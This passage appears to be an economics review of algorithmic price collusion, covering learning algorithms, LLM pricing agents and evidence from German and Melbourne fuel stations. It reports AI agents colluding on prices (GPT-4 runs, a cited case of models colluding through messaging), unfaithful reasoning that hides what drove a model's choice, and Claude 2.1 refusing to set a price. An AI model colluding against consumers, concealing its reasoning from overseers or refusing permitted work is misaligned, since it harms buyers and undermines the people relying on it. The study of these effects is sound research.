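Suppose both sellers' trial prices in the example above average 0.60, a little below the competitive price. Because the trials were independent, r is close to zero, and each seller's first fitted price is 0.65, its best reply to a rival at 0.60. Because both prices rose together, they are now positively correlated in both sellers' histories. This makes buyers look less sensitive to price, so both sellers raise their prices further. If the sellers start at 0.90 instead, their prices fall together, but this also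 creates positive correlation, and the fall stops before prices reach the competitive level.

The theorem covers any number of identical sellers with linear demand, in the limit where both phases are long. Prices end up above the competitive level if every seller's average trial price is above its best reply to the others' average, or if every seller's is below it. With two sellers, at least a quarter of possible pairs of averages meet this condition. The key step in the proof is that once all prices are moving in the same direction relative to their past averages, none can be the first to reverse direction, so the correlation never disappears.

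Baek and colleagues work out exactly where prices end up when all sellers have the same average trial price and vary it very little. If that average is between the competitive and monopoly prices, it becomes the permanent price. If it is below the competitive price, the sellers raise their prices to the monopoly price (or to the highest price allowed). In one set of 2,500 simulated runs that started at 0.66, just below the competitive price of 0.667, about three quarters ended close to the monopoly price and the rest stayed near the competitive one.

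The result also holds in a simulation based on apartment rents in Boston, with 801 representative apartments and 920 representative households. Baek and colleagues treated each apartment as a separate firm and set its costs so that actual rents would be the competitive rents. Monopoly rents would be about 25% higher. For most starting points, the median rent ended above the actual level, and most of the increase came within the first 50 rounds of fitted pricing. Since the simulation assumes that actual rents are competitive, it cannot show whether software has already raised them.

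### What happens if sellers keep experimenting

Larger initial experiments bring prices closer to the competitive level, because they give each seller more data in which its own price changes while its rival's does not. Baek and colleagues' result also depends heavily on sellers stopping their experiments. In two other 2026 papers, by Light and Wang and by Yang and colleagues, sellers keep making small, independent price changes. According to Baek and colleagues, prices in both papers then become competitive, unless the sellers' experiments are correlated or the sellers imitate each other's prices.

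Wu and Zeevi examine cases in between. The scattered outcomes in their simulations arise when sellers' price experiments shrink over time. When two simulated sellers shrank their experiments at the same rate, most pairs settled above the competitive price. When one seller kept experimenting much more than the other, prices clustered near the competitive level. Wu and Zeevi also prove that prices become competitive if the experiments never shrink and are large enough relative to the effect of rivals' prices on demand. In simulations, prices became competitive even when the experiments were far smaller than the proof requires.

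A seller gains by switching to a model that includes its rival if the seller is impatient or the rival adapts slowly, but otherwise it might not. At the monopoly price of 1 in the linear example, each seller earns 0.50 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 0.75 earns 0.5625 while the rival stays at 1. The rival might take a long time to lower its price, because it fits its demand curve to its entire history. Once the rival has fully adapted, though, no fixed price earns the seller more than 0.446, barely above the competitive profit of 0.444.

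Wu and Zeevi's finding that a seller earns more by including rivals' prices is firmer, and holds whatever the other seller does. But in their comparison, two sellers that ignore each other experiment forever, so they earn the competitive profit minus the cost of experimenting. Two sellers already near the monopoly price would both lose profit if one of them started modelling its rival and the market became competitive. Wu and Zeevi argue that such a pair would not stay near that price, because the seller that experiments more gets better estimates, which pushes the other to experiment more too. This argument assumes that a firm with high profits will give up some of them to find out how much more it could earn.

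### A seller that reacts faster

Prices can be high without any of these mistakes. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) studies sellers who compete in the ordinary sense but differ in how quickly they can change their prices.

The linear example shows how this can soften competition. Suppose seller A changes its price once a week, while seller B's software responds within the hour with the most profitable price for B. If A charges p, B's best reply is 0.50 + 0.25p. When A cuts its price, B's price falls too, so A gains fewer customers than it would if B's price stayed fixed, and has less reason to cut. A does best at 0.714, and B replies with 0.679. Both prices are above the competitive 0.667. A earns 0.446 and B earns 0.460, compared with 0.444 each if they set prices at the same time.

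B is charging the price that earns it most that week, so its reply is not a punishment. A rule that matched A's price would have a much larger effect, because A would choose as if it controlled both prices and would charge the monopoly price of 1. But B could earn more by undercutting to 0.75 each time, so matching keeps the price at 1 only if B sticks to its rule.

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for over-the-counter allergy drugs at the five largest online retailers in that category. Some retailers could change prices more often than others and responded automatically to rivals' changes. In a simulation of this market, these differences in technology raised prices at all the retailers and widened the price gaps between similar ones. The data show the differences in technology directly, but the estimated effect on prices also depends on the model of competition.

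These prices could well last. If A bought software as fast as B's, both firms' prices would return to 0.667 and A would earn slightly less than it does now. A would gain by becoming faster than B, but that would only swap their roles and leave prices just as high.

### A learner meets a rival that never responds

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider a seller that does not react to its rival. The rival uses a no-regret algorithm, a learning rule whose average regret shrinks towards zero however the other seller behaves. Regret is the extra profit the rival would have made by charging the best single price throughout. A standard no-regret algorithm is exponential weights, which chooses prices at random but favours those that would have earned the most so far. Hartline (2026) describes it in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review of the field.

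Like the improved Q-learner, a no-regret algorithm uses what every price would have earned. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive when both sellers use one of the common types of no-regret algorithm. In their simplest market, two sellers with no costs offer an identical product, and a buyer who will pay up to 1 takes the cheaper offer. The monopoly price is 1, and the competitive price is close to zero.

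Prices rise if one learner is replaced with a program that draws a random price between 0 and 1 in every round. If the remaining learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p, so its average profit is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.50. The learner settles there and earns 0.25 per round on average. The random seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.50, and averages 0.125. The buyer pays 0.375 on average instead of almost nothing.

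The seller that never responds can do better by choosing its random prices more carefully. Suppose it charges more than p with probability 0.368/p, for every p from 0.368 (which is 1/e) up to just below 1. The learner then earns about 0.368 per round on average at any price in that range. For example, it makes the sale 92% of the time at a price of 0.40, and 37% of the time at a price of almost 1. A tiny adjustment to the rival's prices can make the high price the learner's best choice. The learner then sells in 37% of rounds, and the rival sells in the other 63% at an average price of 0.58. Each seller earns about 0.368 per round, and the buyer pays 0.74 on average.

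Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found these values numerically, for up to 200 possible prices. Their general theorem covers any strategy that earns the second seller at least as much as pricing at random would. Under any such strategy, prices stay well above the competitive level and the learner shares in the profits. But the proof guarantees the second seller only about 1% of the monopoly profit.

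Neither seller in the carefully chosen pair can gain much by switching to any other algorithm. The learner already charges the best price against a rival whose behaviour never changes. The rival cannot gain much either, as long as the learner has no swap regret. This is a stricter standard, under which the learner also could not have earned more by replacing one price with another every time it charged that price. Hartline notes that a rival that plans ahead can sometimes earn even more against a learner that meets only the ordinary standard.

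When two no-regret learners compete in this market, they earn almost nothing. The pairing is unstable because either could raise its profit by switching to prices drawn at random from a fixed distribution. This contradicts the view that high prices come either from threats or from a failure to optimise, a view that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues attribute to Harrington and to Calvano and colleagues.

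The example is limited to two sellers, each of which sees the full range of prices its rival might charge, and a buyer who purchases one unit at any price up to 1. A version in which the seller with the higher price keeps some customers gives similar results if buyers are sensitive enough to price. If the rival made a lasting price cut, the learner would lower its own price too. One could call this disciplining the rival, but the learner would do it only because lower prices had become more profitable, as any competitive seller would. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner report that Hartline would describe some outcomes of this sort as non-competitive behaviour by one firm, and reserve the word "collusion" for cases in which several firms jointly keep the price high.

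## Do faster algorithms and language models behave the same way?

The Q-learning sellers that Calvano and colleagues simulated in 2020 typically needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. A real seller that changed its price once an hour would take 97 years to play that many rounds. For roughly the first 20 of those years, it would choose more than half its prices at random.

Schwalbe in 2018, and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel in 2022, argued that simulations this slow may reveal little about real markets. Changing prices once a minute would cut the wait to 19 months, but Frick points out that a round has to last long enough for buyers to react and for the seller to see the resulting profit. A shop with ten customers a day learns almost nothing from a price that lasts a minute. The discount factor is also hard to reconcile with fast repricing. At 0.95 per round and one round an hour, a seller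 would value a dollar of tomorrow's profit at 29 cents.

Den Boer and his co-authors also ask why a firm would choose such software. If a rival can exploit a Q-learner during its long training, the firm may do better with a different program. According to Frick, they found that a learning algorithm can still make sense if the firm is patient or the algorithm learns fast. Learning speed therefore affects both whether firms would use these programs and how long high prices would take to appear.

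### Learning about every price at once

Q-learning is slow partly because it corrects only one table entry per round. Frick calculates that visiting each of the 3,375 entries 20 times would take 67,500 rounds of random pricing. Even then the sellers would have learned nothing about collusion, because a rival that prices at random does not punish price cuts. They can learn about punishment only once both have mostly stopped experimenting, so learning takes closer to a million rounds in total.

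An obvious remedy is to update the estimates for all prices in every round, as in the previous section. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that this leads to lower prices. They call it synchronous learning, and they call the one-entry method asynchronous. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 in the market from the earlier examples, and each earns 0.322. An asynchronous learner updates only its estimate for 1.78, while a synchronous learner also updates its estimates for all other prices, including 1.62, which would have earned it 0.354.

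Frick writes that synchronous learning is much faster than asynchronous learning but typically brings prices down to the competitive level, while asynchronous learning leaves them high. One likely reason is that the hypothetical profits used in synchronous learning take the rival's price as given, so they include the immediate gain from a price cut but not the effect of any later retaliation.

So the best-known way of speeding up learning also removes most of the problem, but it requires knowledge of demand that many firms lack. Frick asks whether an algorithm that sees only market prices and its own profits can learn quickly and still end up charging high prices.

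### Frick's faster learner

Frick uses an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which replaces the table with two neural networks. One, the critic, estimates how profitable any price would be in any situation. The other, the actor, chooses the price. It differs from Q-learning in several ways that matter here:

- Q-learning treats 1.62 and 1.66 as unrelated labels. A neural network carries over what it learns about one price to nearby prices, and it can choose any price in the range instead of one of 15.
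- The algorithm learns from batches of stored past rounds, while Q-learning uses only the latest one.
- Its experiments are part of the policy. It has to keep a certain amount of randomness on average, but it can experiment less where the best price is clear and more where it is uncertain.
- It maximises average profit per round, so nobody has to pick a discount factor for an hour.

Frick ran 100 pairs of these learners in the usual two-seller market. Some settled on high prices within 50,000 rounds, about 17 times faster than Q-learning. At one price an hour, that would still take firms just under six years.

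The prices were also less profitable than those of Q-learning. The average profit gain was about 30%, compared with 85% in the representative 2020 experiment, and only about one pair in ten exceeded 50%. Frick puts the benchmark for uniform pricing at 40%. Such a benchmark is well above zero because nearly all the permitted prices are above the competitive price. A profit gain of 30% by itself is therefore weak evidence of coordination.

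The better evidence is the previous section's finding that a forced one-round price cut was unprofitable in 36% of the tests (with a margin of error of about six percentage points). In those cases the rival punished the cut with a lower price for one round, and the two sellers then raised their prices step by step. Of the cuts that were unprofitable for one round, 83% were also unprofitable when they lasted five rounds. In one pair that Frick examined closely, a small cut caused no lasting drop in prices, but after a large cut the sellers settled near the competitive price.

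However, the share of unprofitable cuts was already 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, and fell to 29% before rising again. A seller near the competitive price has little to gain from a cut, so the 36% does not measure how often the algorithms learned to collude. Interpreting it also requires looking at the prices and the responses to a cut.

With three sellers, the average profit gain was about 25%, and 30% of price cuts were unprofitable. With four, punishments took about 100,000 rounds to deter a sizeable share of price cuts.

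### Do better learners collude more or less?

Other results for neural-network learners are mixed. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared ordinary Q-learning with two newer algorithms, DQN and PPO. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts its policy using only data from the current policy. Both generally settled closer to the competitive price than ordinary Q-learning did, and pairing one with the other tended to make high prices even less likely. Against Q-learners that had already finished training, the newer algorithms soon earned more, which supports the worry that Q-learners are easy to exploit.

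*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) also found that PPO usually moved towards the competitive price. But Frick reports in a footnote that PPO reached profit gains above 80% in around 5,000 rounds, equivalent to seven months of hourly prices. It charged high prices whatever the rival did, with no punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports both collusive and competitive outcomes for the newer algorithms in the logit market, and attributes much of the difference to how each algorithm explores.

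The same algorithm can therefore give nearly opposite results in similar markets, presumably because researchers choose different settings. Evidence since 2020 has not shown that sophisticated algorithms generally collude better than simple ones, though this was reasonable to suspect at the time, given that a simple algorithm could learn to collude. Nor has it shown that better learners generally compete.

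### Language models need no training period

A large language model can set prices in a market without first spending years learning there. A firm can describe the task in ordinary English and get a price back at once. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, last revised August 2026) tests what happens when two firms do this.

The experiment used the same two-seller market and ran for 300 rounds, or twelve and a half days at one price an hour. In every round, each model receives a prompt with the firm's goal, its unit cost, the most any customer would pay, and the past 100 rounds of prices, sales and profits. The prompt also includes two short files that the model wrote in the previous round, one of plans and one of insights. The model writes down its thoughts, updates the files and sets a price. It is not told the demand formula or that its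 competitor is a program. The two models cannot exchange messages.

Fish and colleagues first checked which models could set sensible prices when they had no competitor. GPT-4 found the profit-maximising price in all three of its trials. Claude 2.1, Claude Instant, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 never did, and two of the three Claude 2.1 trials ended because the model refused to recommend a price. The main experiment therefore used only a 2023 version of GPT-4.

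Every prompt told the model that its top priority was the user's long-run profit, and none mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars. The researchers compared two ways of finishing the instruction:

- The "profit prompt" repeated the goal and added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The "undercutting prompt" encouraged risky or aggressive experiments, and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

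Each prompt had 21 runs, and both led to prices above the competitive price of 1.47. With the undercutting prompt, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, and the average profit corresponds to a profit gain of about 55%. The profit prompt led to significantly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.93, and to profits close to the monopoly level.

Asker and his co-authors found that giving Q-learners the information that demand falls as prices rise could change the outcome substantially, and only the undercutting prompt contains this information. But when Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a lower price than the competitor's would usually sell more, it answered yes 20 times out of 20 with each prompt. The extra sentence added nothing GPT-4 couldn't already report, so it must have affected prices by changing what the model focused on.

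When one seller had the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the second seller charged less than its rival and earned more. Fish and colleagues also rewrote the undercutting prompt to say that profit received sooner is always better, and the average price was practically unchanged. For Q-learners, by contrast, making future profit count for less by lowering the discount factor had removed most of the profit gain.

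### Worries about price wars

The models' notes offer a possible explanation. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. All but 18 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% came from runs with the profit prompt.

What a model writes may not determine its price. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) cites research in which models that used hints mentioned them less than 20% of the time. Fish and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that would be impossible with human managers. They returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and asked it for a price again. A later section discusses the problem of monitoring models' reasoning.

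Across 3,024 such tests, prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The effect was nearly three times as large in runs with the undercutting prompt, which suggests that the profit prompt had already made the models cautious. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers erased the insights in both experiments, so erasing them cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

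This is good evidence that plans about price wars can raise prices, but weaker evidence that such plans explain most of the gap between actual and competitive prices. The effect was modest, and only about one sentence in 370 mentioned a price war.

It is also doubtful whether the models punished price cuts hard enough to deter them. Fish and colleagues estimated how each model's price responded to its rival's last price in ordinary play. With the profit prompt, when the rival's price was 0.10 lower, the model set its own price about 0.01 lower in the next round, and some of that reduction carried over into later rounds. Fish and colleagues interpret this as consistent with a reward-punishment scheme.

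But suppose both sellers are charging the monopoly price and one cuts to 1.66 and stays there. If the rival responded only as strongly as this estimate implies, its price would settle at around 1.87, and the first seller would earn about 0.39 per round, up from 0.34. A large cut might provoke a much stronger reaction than these everyday price changes do, but if it does not, the models are trying to avoid a price war that would not happen.

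### Newer models and different information

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 profit-prompt runs with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier and has since replaced. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit gain was about 43%. GPT-5.2 therefore still priced well above the competitive level, but its profits, unlike GPT-4's, were not close to the monopoly level.

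Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran the same experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, an older and cheaper model. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, and 76% of its runs ended above the competitive level. But with the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. For this model, a sentence in the prompt that most managers would consider harmless made the difference between high and competitive prices.

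The information a model receives matters as well as its instructions. Bichler and colleagues tested more recent models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, in a harsher market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. In one set-up, the model received the full record of past prices, including its rival's, and set a new price every round. In another, it received only a summary of its own results and, every 25 rounds, produced a set of probabilities from which the software drew its prices. When both sellers used the first set-up, they kept prices so high that buyers received 15% of the available surplus. When both used the second, they competed, and buyers received 95%.

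To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the logit market. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price increase, as did replacing the full record with a summary. They ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so these figures are rough.

Hiding information does not reliably produce competition, either. In a single run, only one of two competing models could see its rival's price, and that model kept returning to a high price. The other model's own sales showed that high prices were profitable, so it raised its price too, usually staying a little below its rival's. The model that could not see its rival's price earned 71% of the profits.

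Bichler and colleagues also had language models compete against conventional learning algorithms. The model in the second set-up earned 71–72% of the profits against four slower learners over 2,000 rounds, by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. A firm could therefore have a good reason to switch to a language model even if it didn't expect high prices.

The model in the first set-up did badly against a learner that, like the synchronous learners, worked out what every price would have earned. In one run this learner stayed just below the model's high price and took 71% of the profits. After about 200 rounds the model abandoned its high price, and both prices fell. Two language models may therefore keep prices high only as long as neither firm replaces its model with an algorithm that is better at undercutting.

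### Markets with different language models

Competing firms may buy software built on different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested four-seller markets with cheap models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a low-cost DeepSeek model. Lee turned their reasoning off or down to the minimum, and none is among its maker's strongest models today. The models received a shortened form of the profit prompt, and Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each.

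With four sellers in the logit market, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

| Sellers | Average profit gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
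| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The four GPT sellers had a negative profit gain because, in most runs, their prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many buyers bought nothing. An investigator who looked only at profits could mistake this market for a competitive one.

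Mixing models did not consistently lower profits. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. The market with one of each model was clearly more competitive than the average single-model market, but the markets that mixed Gemini with either Claude or DeepSeek were more profitable than those models' single-model results would suggest. Lee warns against relying on any one of the two-model results, since none remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

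The opening prices explain much of the pattern. Every Gemini seller started at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, and then these two models almost stopped changing them. Markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices because they had started higher. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at 3.00, and the models described this as stable cooperation even though they earned less than half the competitive profit.

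Once prices had settled, after round 30, sellers rarely punished a rival for undercutting them. Gemini sellers responded by lowering their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. DeepSeek sellers benefited from this. In markets with two DeepSeek and two Gemini sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged less on average (1.79 against 1.85) and earned considerably more.

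A rival that cut its price further could probably have earned much more. Lee calculates that if three sellers stay at the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting to 1.50. So these markets look more like those in the previous section, where prices were high without any threat of retaliation, than like the Q-learning experiment of 2020. The models seldom retaliated in this experiment, although they can write about retaliation.

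### What is still artificial

Language models largely remove the speed objection, since prices can become high within days without any training in the market, but the markets in these experiments are no more realistic. The studies of neural networks and language models described here have at most four sellers, constant costs, and no firms entering or leaving. Fish and colleagues tested small random changes in demand and sellers of unequal quality, and prices stayed above the competitive level in both cases. A lasting fall in one firm's costs, which the 2020 experiment also left out, would be a harder test.

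Frick's two sellers also have an advantage that real ones may lack, because they use the same learning algorithm, start at the same moment and learn together for all 50,000 rounds. Firms that bought their software in different years would be using pricing policies that had not learned together. Frick suggests testing a trained algorithm against one that is just starting to learn, but has not yet done so.

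The experiments may understate the risk of collusion because they let sellers communicate only through prices, whereas a business may give its software access to email or a marketplace's messaging system. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

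## What happened to fuel prices when stations adopted pricing software?

Petrol stations are a good place to look for these effects outside a simulation because neighbouring stations sell nearly the same product, and several countries make them report every price change to a public database. The main study of this kind covers Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, according to the trade press. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had local rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

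No list of adopters existed, so the researchers had to infer from prices which stations had the software. How reliable the result is depends largely on how accurately they identified those stations.

### The price records

A January 2021 draft under the same title (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes the data and method at length. German stations must report each price change within a minute to a federal transparency unit, which passes it on to websites, phone apps and car navigation systems. The draft uses reports from 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018, mainly of prices for Super E5, by far the most common grade of petrol.

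For each station, the researchers took the average weekday price between 7am and 9pm, then subtracted taxes and that day's wholesale price at the nearest of eight refinery and storage areas. The average margin was 8.3 cents per litre, on a pump price of €1.36. They treated each of the 5,781 postcodes as a separate market, of which 2,094 had a single station and 1,307 had two.

### Guessing who had the software

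Suppliers advertised their software as reacting quickly and continuously to the market, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in three measures of each station's pricing. The table shows each measure's average before and after the change, for stations that had one.

| Marker | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price changes per day | 6 | 9 |
| Average size of a price change | 2.7 cents | 2.9 cents |
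| Time taken to respond to a rival's price change | 64 minutes | 54 minutes |

For each marker, the researchers tested every week as a possible break and picked the one where behaviour before and after differed most clearly. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two markers had statistically significant breaks within four weeks of each other. The draft's introduction puts the share of adopters at about 30%, but its count of 3,323 stations is closer to 21%.

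The version that the journal accepted replaced one marker, the size of price changes, with two new ones, the station's responsiveness to crude oil prices and to local weather (summarised in Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). About 20% of stations had breaks in at least two of the four markers.

The timing of the breaks supports the method. In the 2021 draft, more than half of the flagged stations changed their behaviour in the spring or summer of 2017, as the software was reaching the market. If the breaks had been spread evenly over the three years, about a sixth would have fallen in those months.

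But breaks are very common, and 13,133 stations had a significant one in at least one marker. If a station's three markers all broke at random dates, two of the breaks would fall within four weeks of each other about 15% of the time. The markers are also related, since a station that changes its price nine times a day instead of six will tend to change it sooner after a rival does, even if it ignores the rival. So some of the flagged stations probably had no new software.

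Sources disagree about whether even the best-known supplier, the Danish company a2i Systems, has operated in Germany. A trade magazine reported in December 2017 that German stations had been able to buy a2i's software since that summer. The company told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany, but Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted its software.

### Why the brand's decision matters

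Simply comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading. A station might buy software because a new competitor is reducing its margin, for example, which would make the software look less profitable than it is. In the 2021 draft, flagged stations were in denser areas and faced more competition even before they adopted. A simple comparison with controls shows almost no effect on margins.

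The researchers therefore used an instrument, a variable that makes a station more likely to adopt the software but is otherwise unrelated to its margin. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can train staff, provide technical support and pay part of the cost, and it makes these decisions for the whole country, without regard to conditions at one station. When this share rose by 10 percentage points, a station's own chance of adopting rose by about 6.5 points. The researchers then estimated how margins changed with the part of adoption that this share predicted.

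The instrument works only if the brand affects the station's margin through the software alone. If a head office decided in 2017 to review its prices more often and aim for higher margins, without buying any software, its stations would still show breaks in the markers. They would count as adopters, and the estimate would include their higher margins as an effect of software.

Two checks make this less likely. When the researchers used the adoption rate of an unrelated brand instead, the effect disappeared. When they used the quality of local broadband, which much of this software needs, the effect was similar though somewhat larger. Adoption was also patchy within brands, and none of the five largest had reached 40% by the end of 2018. But the broadband check covers only the results for individual stations, because two stations in one postcode have the same broadband data. The result for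 pairs of stations therefore depends on the brand instrument.

Random errors in labelling stations as adopters or non-adopters also tend to make the instrumental-variable estimate too large. They weaken the measured link between the brand's adoption and the station's, and the method divides by that link. Assad and colleagues argue that overlooking some adopters would make the estimated effect too small, which is true of a simple comparison without an instrument.

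### Margins rose where both stations adopted

In the 2021 draft, adoption raised a station's margin by 0.8 cents per litre on average, or about 9%. The effect depended on the local market:

| Who adopted | Change in margin (cents per litre) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A station with no rival in its postcode | +0.3 | 0.5 |
| A station with at least one rival | +0.9 | 0.2 |
| One station in a two-station market | −0.8 | 0.8 |
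| Both stations in a two-station market | +3.2 | 1.2 |

Only the second and fourth results are statistically significant. The 3.2-cent increase is 38% of the average margin in two-station markets without adopters, but the data are consistent with anything from about 1 to 5.5 cents. The estimate also comes from only about 100 postcodes where both stations adopted. Of nearly 1,300 two-station markets, about 780 never had an adopter and 390 had only one. In 69, the second station adopted after the first, and in roughly 30 more both adopted in the same month.

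The estimated effect in markets where every station adopted has changed between versions. The 2020 working paper by Assad and others, which used a different grade of petrol, gave 28%, and the January 2021 draft gave 38%. In their June 2023 summary, Clark and Ershov put it at almost 40% for markets with two or three stations and raised the average effect of adoption from 9% to about 15%. Ershov (2024), a seminar summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, gave 30%. The abstract of the published version describes the pattern, which has been the same throughout, but gives no percentage.

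### A delay of about a year

Margins rose gradually after the second station adopted the software. In the 2021 draft, they were 0.6 cents higher over the first six months, 1.2 cents higher over the next six and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last figure is significant at the 95% level. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as the software gradually learning not to compete, as the simulated Q-learning sellers did.

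The comparison with Q-learning is loose. A station that changes its price nine times a day makes about 3,300 changes a year, while Q-learning sellers typically needed 850,000 rounds. Commercial software could start with a large advantage because, according to Clark and Ershov, it first trains on historical data. But people can be slow too. The vitamin cartels of the 1990s took several years to raise their prices.

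The stations' reactions to each other provide more direct evidence. When both stations in a market had adopted the software, the chance that one would match the other's price cut with its own cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. Responses to price increases did not become more common. Undercutting also seems to have fallen. In markets with no adopters, the station that was usually more expensive charged less than its rival on about 10% of days. Adoption by both stations lowered that share by an estimated 13 percentage points. The estimate can't be exactly right, because it is larger than the original 10%, but it suggests that little undercutting remained. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned from each other's responses that a price cut would not be profitable, because the rival would follow at once.

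Part of this finding follows from the method, which used faster responses to rivals as one of the markers of adoption. The method does not explain the difference between responses to cuts and responses to increases. That difference is also harder to explain as ordinary competition, because in the linear example from the section on high prices without punishment, a competitive seller's best reply rises as well as falls with its rival's price. But matching a cut is much milder than the simulated punishments, in which both sellers went far below the price that had provoked them. The quicker matching also began within the first six months, well before margins clearly rose.

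### What else could have raised margins?

Software might raise margins without affecting competition, by predicting demand or wholesale costs more accurately. Assad and colleagues reply that this would also benefit stations with no rivals, whose margins did not rise significantly. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the gap between the increases, 0.9 cents with rivals and 0.3 cents without, is smaller than its margin of error of about 1.1 cents, so the two groups may not differ at all. The two-station markets are stronger evidence, because better forecasting should have helped the first station in a market to adopt the software, but that station did not benefit.

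Two features of the German market could also matter. Stations can see their rivals' prices almost immediately, so price cuts are easy to detect. And since 2015 Shell had promised its loyalty-card holders the lowest price among the ten nearest stations, which two earlier studies found raised average prices. Both features predate the data, so neither can by itself explain a change in 2017 or 2018. Assad and colleagues also found similar results when they excluded all markets with a Shell station and, separately, all data from 2016. The software's effect may still depend on public prices, in which case it might be smaller in markets where rivals' prices are hard to see.

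Rival stations may also have bought the same program. Assad and colleagues acknowledge that a common supplier could have coordinated their prices. The rent-software cases raise this possibility more directly. Clark and Ershov call for competition authorities to take a census of fuel-pricing software, partly to distinguish coordination through a shared supplier from coordination between different programs.

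Another possible explanation is that the software reacts faster than a rival does. Brown and MacKay showed that this can raise both sellers' prices without collusion. Assad and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely, because margins did not rise when only one station adopted. But on average, a break in response time shortened the delay by only ten minutes, from just over an hour. If adopters were barely faster than other stations, their adoption was a poor test of how a large difference in speed affects prices.

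They also doubt that the programs were simply making mistakes, because margins would then have been high from the start and might have fallen as the programs learned to compete. That argument applies to some kinds of error, but not to the one Baek and colleagues modelled, in which prices can start near the competitive level and drift upwards.

Published descriptions of the software do little to settle the question. The one for a2i's program describes a neural network that takes in rivals' prices, sales, traffic and weather, then sets prices to meet the station's goals. It does not mention exploration, and it leaves unclear whether the program aims for the best result now or over a longer period. A program that only chose the best price for the moment, based on rivals' past behavior, could not learn to collude. Another supplier says that 80–90% of station owners keep the default settings,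 and some suppliers advertise avoiding price wars as a benefit.

The price records therefore fit explanations that involve both stations better than those in which one station prices more cleverly. But a learned punishment, a fixed rule to match every cut, or a shared supplier could each produce the same records. A researcher with access to the programs could repeat the forced-cut test from the simulations. The stations' own price cuts are a poor substitute for forced ones, because stations may cut prices in response to changes in cost or demand.

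### What Melbourne's stations did without algorithms

Australian evidence shows that people with enough data can produce a similar rise in margins. The major fuel retailers uploaded every station's price to a platform run by Informed Sources every 15 or 30 minutes. They could see each other's prices on the platform, but drivers had no access to it. The economist David Byrne studied Melbourne prices from 2007 to 2013, and UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports that margins rose by about 30% over that period.

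Pricing staff made these decisions, and Byrne found that they bargained through their prices. At first, all the retailers raised prices every Wednesday and then let them fall over the week. BP and Coles went first and tolerated Woolworths waiting a few hours and picking up extra customers. When Woolworths waited too long, the dominant retailer withdrew its increase, and it once priced below wholesale cost for four weeks. Eventually, the retailers settled on having a handful of stations raise prices first and the rest follow over several days. In Australia's petrol cartels of the 1990s, coordinating an increase had taken 40 to 45 phone calls.

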